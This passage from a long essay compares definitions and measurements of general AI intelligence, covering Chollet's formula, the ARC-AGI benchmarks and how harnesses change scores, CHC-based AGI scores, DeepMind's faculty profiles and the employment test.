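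Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the measure "is not literal". They use it for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum that extends well beyond human ability and ends at AIXI. To say what counts as AGI, they describe a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

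## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

The top-scoring agent on Legg and Hutter's measure has unlimited computing power, so it can consider every possibility before it acts. Wang thinks a system needs intelligence when it can't do that, and defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

A system has insufficient knowledge when it doesn't know a procedure that would solve the problem perfectly. It has insufficient resources when it can't carry out such a procedure, usually because that would take too long. A calculator dividing two numbers has enough of both. A doctor whose patient's symptoms fit several illnesses usually lacks both, because no procedure is sure to identify the illness and there isn't time to run every test.

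Wang also describes the conditions under which an intelligent system works. It is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is open, meaning people can give it tasks with any content, even tasks beyond its current skills.

For Wang, adaptation means using past experience to predict the future and to decide how to allocate limited time and memory. An attempt counts even if it fails, so a farmer who plants according to the last twenty years' weather has adapted sensibly even if a freak frost kills the crop. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "a constant and invariant ability", such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. The ordinary program may well be the better choice where little changes, because it is simpler and more efficient.

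This makes the definition hard to turn into a test, since a tester who saw only a system's results would misjudge its intelligence. The tester could measure how fast performance improves, which Wang writes as S′(t), but a system may improve faster just because it gets more practice. Chollet's definition accounts for the amount of practice.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. Efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the final test differed from its training. If two people who have never played cards practise a new game for an hour, and one then plays much better than the other, that person is more intelligent by this definition.

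Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, and skill to the "skill program" that it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program.

Slightly simplified in notation, a system's intelligence is the average, over all the tasks in some chosen scope, of

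ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E).

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the tester places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of training on the task, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to level θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time gets a lower score.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already has at the start.
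- E is experience, the relevant information that is new to the system, added up over the steps of its training.
- GD is generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, together with everything the system knew at the start. GD is the share of the solution that is still missing.

The "solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill. Chollet measures P, E and GD in bits of program length, the same way Legg and Hutter measured complexity, and divides them by the length of the solution.

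Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2 for both. GD is 0.4 for both. The quick learner reaches the required skill after 300 bits of relevant new information, and the slow one after 600. The quick learner's fraction is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, and the slow one's is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. They end up equally skilled, but the quick learner is more intelligent by this measure.

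Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than 0", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels the test point correctly.

Chollet concludes that a program must be longer to be ready for surprises, so the simplest program that fits the past may predict the future poorly. This challenges Occam's razor, on which Legg and Hutter based their weights. But the example shows only that the simple rule can fail. If the test point had been −0.2, labeled "false", the simple rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

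### How developers can buy skill

Chollet included generalization difficulty (GD) in the formula because developers can give a program high skill at a task through extensive training. OpenAI trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. Five also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

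With enough data, even a very crude method works. A developer could store a good response to each of a vast number of game situations and have the program look up the closest match to the current one. If these situations covered the game densely enough, the program would play superbly, but it would be no better at any other game.

A program like this scores close to zero on Chollet's formula. When training covers nearly everything in the test, the shortest program that solves the training tasks perfectly also passes the test, so GD is close to zero. The same happens if programmers build in the solution from the start, because P is then 1 and GD is zero, with no part of the solution missing.

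One odd consequence of Chollet's definition is that a surgeon gets no credit for operations she already performs perfectly. Chollet accepts this because he regards skill as the output of intelligence. Someone who agrees with Minsky that intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems will think Chollet has defined something else.

The formula has some of the same difficulties as Legg and Hutter's. Nobody can compute it, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. The tester also has to choose the scope and the values, which Chollet calls subjective. He recommends tasks that matter to people, and he rejects a universal scale because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

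Unlike Wang, Chollet leaves out computing time and energy, though he suggests that others could add them.

### From the formula to grid puzzles

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. The test is designed to control these terms rather than calculate them. It contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" for a new grid.

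In one puzzle, each "before" grid contains separate red and blue shapes. In the "after" grid, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver gets a new "before" grid and must place every coloured square correctly in the "after" grid, with no partial credit.

The puzzle needs no language or school knowledge. It relies on ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that people probably have from birth or very early in life. Chollet, following developmental psychologists, calls these ideas Core Knowledge, and relying on them is meant to give people and machines similar priors. Three examples give the solver little experience, and the hidden test puzzles all differ from the published ones, so developers can't prepare for them individually.

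The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Progress came much faster once language models could reason at length before answering. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model did well at about $4,500 per puzzle, and that a Google model later scored above 96% at about $7 per puzzle.

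Success also exposed weaknesses in the puzzles. Most took only one or two steps of reasoning, similar rules kept coming up, and a program could find many answers by trying huge numbers of possibilities. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but a rule may depend on context, and later steps often depend on the result of earlier ones. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with thirty seconds on the first version.

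At first o3 scored only about 3%, against 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post. By early 2026 a Google model had passed that human average with 84.6%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's competition with a system that runs offline and scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles.

Some of this skill may come from training data rather than efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

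The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A model can invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The colour code shows that hiding the test puzzles is not enough when developers can produce endless similar ones, though it doesn't show how much such training raised the scores.

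### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are hidden. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

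This fixes a weakness Chollet admitted in 2019, which is that solvers given a fixed set of examples can't choose what to find out next. He suggested letting solvers request more examples and scoring them by how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3 similarly counts the actions a solver takes, both to explore and to carry out a plan, but not its thinking or other internal work.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had completed. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they took and uses someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the human baseline. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

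(h / a)².

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The foundation caps each level at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap of 1.15 as well, which would allow 132%.) Later levels have more weight. Here is an invented game with five levels:

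| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 120 | 6.25% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to about 1.69. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 11.25%, although the AI completed three of the five levels. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. The final result is the average over all the games.

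A low score can therefore mean that the AI was slow or that it failed. The foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so every completed level earns at least 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% must have failed most of the levels.

All the leading models were in that position at the launch. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It had scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how fast the scores rose after the launch. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks during a test and controls what the model can remember.

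| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), and Faisal notes that the model needed the adapted harness to reach it.

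The newest results, from early December, are for systems built specially for the foundation's competition. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The group had won a trial competition in 2025 with 12.58%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours, using an openly available model and one graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then wrote down which rules they had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

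### Which system took the test

OpenAI was puzzled by its low scores in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the problem to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and left it only its past moves and some brief notes. When that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

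Bigio and Sanders changed the settings to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester would score 48%, so the model was still behind people, but by much less than the official figure suggested.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The "effort" setting in this table controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

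| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning, reasoning effort hardly affects performance. Without the adapter, Astra did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. This may be because a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

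The two columns describe two different systems that contain the same model, so neither column alone shows Astra's real ability. Chollet defines an intelligent system as including a memory and a rule for updating it after each piece of feedback. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning changes that rule.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it treats every provider's model alike and because a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The first reason is a good one for using the harness to compare models. The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both.

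Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. A team at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the harness had added priors that suited one game but not the other, so the 97.1% partly reflected the Duke team's intelligence.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general method. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. They scored about 99% without changing the models, but only on the public games, which developers can study in advance. The foundation has published a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

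### Whether earlier training counts as experience

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the count only includes actions taken during the game, so it leaves out everything the model learned beforehand.

Chollet's formula would include what a model learned before the test. If the system being tested is the trained model, that learning is part of P, its prior knowledge. If the system is the untrained network together with its training method, the learning is part of E, its experience. Either way it lowers the score, because the formula divides by the sum of P and E. Only information relevant to the task counts, so practising on a million similar games would lower a model's score on grid games, but reading French history wouldn't.

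Nobody can measure the relevant part of a language model's training. In 2019, Chollet advised comparing only systems with similar priors. He wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes "should not be benchmarked using such a test". Applied strictly, this rule would probably exclude every large language model from ARC.

The foundation instead tries to design games for which earlier training is little help. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and they have to differ from existing video games and from each other. The designers reject a pair of games as too similar if one program that solves both is less than half the combined length of two separate programs. This check is sensible for the games they know about, but they can't apply it to private practice games that a developer may have generated.

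People don't start from nothing either. The human testers were adults with decades of experience, and some had presumably played a lot of video games. A full comparison would have to count all that experience, along with whatever evolution built into their brains.

How efficient a very small model looks depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde, describes training such a model from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1 and 7% from ARC-AGI-2. The leading models do far better, but they were trained on far more data. If solving 44% of the puzzles were good enough, Vakde's model might be the more efficient learner on them, but it would score almost nothing on a wider range of tasks because it can only do ARC puzzles. Chollet avoids this problem by comparing only systems that can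 learn the same tasks to the same level.

Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra was more efficient than ARC Prize's human testers in actions but much less efficient in money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the testers were paid about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Full marks and AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In spring 2026 it published its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, commenting, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra scored 99.9% in September, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and that it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

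The definition covers "any skill", which justifies treating failure and success differently, even if the test can then look like one that AI is allowed to fail but not to pass. One skill that people learn efficiently and a machine can't is enough to show that the machine isn't AGI by this definition. Success at 110 hidden games can't show that there is no such skill. The spring "receipt" was also weaker than it looked because the harness probably caused some of the failures.

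With this caution, ARC Prize also admits that the test covers only part of the definition. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike much of real life. Chollet warned in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He hoped that a machine as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on the first puzzles but only 0.50% on the games, which suggests that he was right to be careful, even if the harness explains some of the drop.

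Wang's objection to defining intelligence by a set of problems applies here too, because coloured grids are a very specific choice. The games do require a player to adapt without enough knowledge, which is half of Wang's definition. But players can take as long as they like over each move, and they face only one game at a time. A system could get full marks and still be useless when several urgent tasks came in at once.

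The test still taught researchers something, because its designers' prediction was wrong. They expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person, but Astra needed fewer. They are now looking for new tests, perhaps of open-ended invention. If they keep looking and find nothing that people still learn more efficiently than machines, that would be better evidence of AGI, as they define it, than a perfect score on any one test.

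## Intelligence as the range of human mental abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar grid games, but people also use their minds to follow films, remember what a friend told them last week, and notice that someone on the phone is upset. Some researchers therefore list human mental abilities and count a machine as generally intelligent only if it matches people across the whole list. They have to decide which abilities to include and how to combine the results.

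### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known definition of this kind takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges abilities in three levels, with the general factor at the top. Below that are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge). Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) counts nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones, though the numbers differ between versions of the theory.

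Psychologists infer the levels from correlations between tests. People who know many words tend to know many facts, and people who are good at rotating shapes in their heads tend to be good at paper-folding puzzles. Scores on all four tests rise together to some extent, which is the evidence for a general factor. But the two knowledge scores correlate more closely with each other than with the two spatial scores, so psychologists add a broad ability for knowledge and another for visual processing.

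Most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this theory, at least implicitly.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models. The paper adapts the broad abilities in CHC theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. The table gives the paper's scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

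| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
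| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly find every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides into smaller abilities with their own points. In retrieval, for instance, a system can earn up to 6 points for producing ideas fluently and 4 for not making things up. Both models got 4 for fluency and none for accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a system and grade it. They accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

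Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. To earn points, a model has to retain something it has learned, such as the name of a person it "met" yesterday, and use it later. A model can seem to do this if its developers put a record of old conversations into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive and won't be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Another contortion is searching the web to make up for unreliable recall.

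*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why written-out reasoning wasn't also treated as a contortion. Written-out reasoning lets a model use its skill at writing to make up for poor logic, and GPT-5 could use it during the tests. The post is right that it is hard to decide what counts as a contortion. Nobody thinks keeping a diary is cheating in everyday life, but it is still useful to know which systems need one.

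The 57% is now out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published total for a 2026 model. A current model would probably do better. For example, GPT-5 got no points for inferring unstated rules from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra has since done something similar in ARC's games. It is harder to guess whether any current model would still get zero for memory storage.

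### How the averaging rule changes the score

The total of 57 is the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities don't compensate for one another in this way. In people, reasoning depends on working memory, and learning depends on long-term memory. Complex machines are similarly limited by their weakest parts. Fourati concludes that a measure of general intelligence should penalise an uneven profile.

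One way to do this is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. With two domains, scores of 90% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1.

For GPT-5, the nine scores above zero multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00726.

Multiplying by the tenth score, zero, makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a tiny number, one millionth, which could stand for the smallest ability a test can detect. The size of that number turns out to matter a lot:

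| GPT-5's memory storage counts as | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| One hundred-millionth | 10% |
| One millionth | 15% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 49% |

No test of memory could tell whether GPT-5 had a millionth of an adult's ability or a thousandth, but the choice doubles its score. Even the units matter. Fourati's formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where a millionth would be the table's second row, but the published result of 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1. (It is 16% instead of 15% because Fourati took GPT-5's total as 58%.)

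Fourati doesn't rely on the geometric mean alone. Both means belong to a family,

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. When p is 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest domain controls the result. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This avoids picking a single value of p, but someone still has to pick the range. It also doesn't remove the problem of the zero. If GPT-5's memory counted as 1%, its 24% would become about 36%.

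In support of these figures, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. Fourati also simulated raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% and found a large gain. With the published scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. The two means rise by different amounts only because their formulas differ. To find out how much more a system with a better memory can do, someone would have to build one and test it.

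Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean can mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and they warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however quickly it works. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. For GPT-5, the weights affect the score less than the type of average does. Counting memory storage twice would lower its score from 57% to 52%, and leaving out speed would raise it to 60%.

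These choices affect the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, which is the part of the paper people are most likely to repeat, but they don't affect what counts as an AGI. A system with full marks in every domain scores 100% with any of these averages and any weights, and a system that falls short in a domain with nonzero weight scores less.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind has avoided giving AI systems a single total score. Its first framework, Levels of AGI (2023), graded systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "competent" system did at least as well as half of them, an "expert" one as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" one as well as 99%. The framework classed ChatGPT as "emerging", the level below competent. But it didn't specify a set of tasks, so nobody could use it to calculate a system's level.

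The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 is more specific, listing ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Testing has three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an outside party should check them and the results.
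2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. They should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile in which a system might beat 95% of people at reasoning, 60% at perception and 10% at learning. Testers don't have to decide how to weigh these faculties against each other, but they still have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty.

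Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI. They say that a system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. Both judgments depend on the system's weakest faculty, as does the result of Fourati's formula when p is extremely low.

Most people in the sample would fall short of this standard, which requires being above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair correlated at 0.5, roughly as human mental tests do, and the scores followed the usual bell curve, one in eleven would. Most people would also fall short of the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues, who say that full marks mean mastery of every domain, which is much more than having a college degree.

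So far, researchers have built tests for parts of the framework. Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest evaluation gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes the winner of the executive functions track, a set of simple games whose goals or rules can change partway through. In one game, the model Claude Haiku wrote that building a farm had been a critical mistake, but kept building it and lost its chance to recover.

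The games seem well suited to testing flexibility. But only five people tried them, far from a representative sample, and the blog post acknowledges that success at them may not carry over to real work. *Gubernaut* (2026) uses the ten faculties to describe how adding one piece of software changes an AI agent, and claims to have measured two of the faculties. CHC has also led to new tests, including *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process sound. None of these gives a full profile of a leading system.

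### Reasons to use people as the standard

Hendrycks and colleagues say they start with humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. People who ask about AGI also usually want to know how machines compare with humans, and Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't establish where humans fall on its scale.

Unlike Krakauer's scores, a human standard also stays fixed when machines change, because a well-educated adult can do about the same things this year as last year. Psychologists developed CHC to explain human test scores long before language models existed, so a wish to promote or criticise those models couldn't have influenced it. Aguilera Briones points out that such motives could still influence later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and recommends that researchers disclose those decisions.

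Developers can use a profile of human abilities, like the profiles based on the 18 rubrics, to decide whether to work on a model's memory or its vision. Burnell and colleagues add that such a profile doesn't replace testing a system on the job it will do.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot had died. They think human tests of intelligence and personality can mislead in the same way when given to language models, and they want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. One of them, Olawale Salaudeen, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

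Their main requirement is measurement invariance. Let X be a test score, ξ the ability behind it and g the group that the test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of ability y, where F gives the probabilities of the different scores. In words, people with the same ability should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test written in difficult English fails this requirement if it gives lower scores to recent immigrants who are just as good at arithmetic.

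Researchers can't directly observe ξ, the factor a question is meant to measure, so they check how strongly the answers are related to it. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the person is inventive and "finds clever ways to do things". Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item in a human sample, but only about 6% in GPT-4's answers, so the item doesn't seem to measure the same thing in both. But the questionnaire tests personality, and all 100 sets of answers came from one old model, so the result doesn't show that tests of ability fail too.

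Digit span is a better example for intelligence. A psychologist reads digits aloud and the person repeats them, either in the same order or backwards. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, report that people manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. They gave the test to six openly available models, which repeated even 50 digits forwards almost perfectly. The smaller models began to fail after 15 to 20 digits when repeating them backwards.

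The test is hard for people because the digits are gone once they have heard them. A model still has the digits in its context window, so its task is more like copying a phone number from a piece of paper. These models' scores therefore don't show that they have seven times a person's short-term memory. A model's scores on the forwards and backwards versions of the test can also differ in a way that people's rarely do. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), one small model scored at the 99.6th percentile of the human scale forwards and the 2nd backwards.

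A low score can be just as hard to interpret. In another of de Langis and colleagues' tests, the model sees a row of letters and has to respond to the middle one while ignoring the rest. When the other letters point to the wrong response, people are right at least 93% of the time, while the models were right only about 40% to 60%. The models may have been bad at ignoring distractions, but de Langis and colleagues suggest they may also have had trouble finding the middle letter. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, to match the time pressure on people. That seems a fair comparison with people in a hurry, but it doesn't show what the models could do if they were allowed to reason first.

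Hendrycks and colleagues propose safeguards that only partly answer these worries. They advise testers to reword questions, in case a model has seen them in training, and to use the best tests available at the time instead of relying on one dataset. This helps show that a model can really do a task, but not that the task draws on the same ability in a model as in a person.

They could reply that it doesn't need to. Their definition is about whether an AI can match an educated adult, and a model that repeats 50 digits has done so, whatever its method. Burnell and colleagues explicitly take this view of their own framework, which they say is about what a system can accomplish, not how.

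The reply works for the tasks on the test, but testers also want to draw conclusions about other tasks. With people, they can rely on a century of evidence that someone who does well at one memory task will probably do well at others. There is much less evidence of this kind for machines, and the example of digit span suggests that the human pattern may not hold. A test for machines therefore has to cover more tasks directly.

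Writing special tests for AI would also be difficult. Psychologists check a test on a sample from the population it is meant for, and Sühr and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the population of language models is. Thousands of models are available, but many are variants of a few originals, and new models keep replacing old ones.

### Whether human abilities are the right list

CHC can miss abilities that minds need, because it is based on differences between people. If every adult can do something equally well, their scores don't vary, and factor analysis can't detect the ability. Nearly every adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard, so intelligence tests for adults don't need to cover this, but a machine might not know it. The taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues is less likely to have such gaps, because it also draws on experiments, brain imaging and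 studies of patients. It includes this knowledge under intuitive physics.

The list may also include things that don't matter much. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' speed tests, the system has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network, though they still want testers to measure it. They also criticise earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people.

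*a bad definition of agi* raises the more basic objection that an AI might consist of several simple parts that are intelligent only together. A test that switches off some of the parts, such as an external memory, would then wrongly fail the AI. The post compares such an AI to the tines, aliens from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts so quickly that it forms one intelligent person.

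This is a good argument for testing the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. They would include its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools. They concede that a system that looks up the date of a battle on the internet has shown that it can search but not that it remembers the date.

Both groups admit their lists are incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skills, and their examples are all in English. Burnell and colleagues expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They also say researchers still need to learn how much each faculty matters in practice. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects, but nobody has yet measured how much weakness in one faculty limits the work a system can do.

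## Intelligence as the ability to do paid human work

Some researchers and companies define human-level AI by the work it can do, whatever abilities it uses. They do so because an employer can't tell from a profile of a system's mental faculties whether it can keep the company's accounts.

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson proposed measuring progress towards human-level AI by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) still lists the employment test among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

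OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

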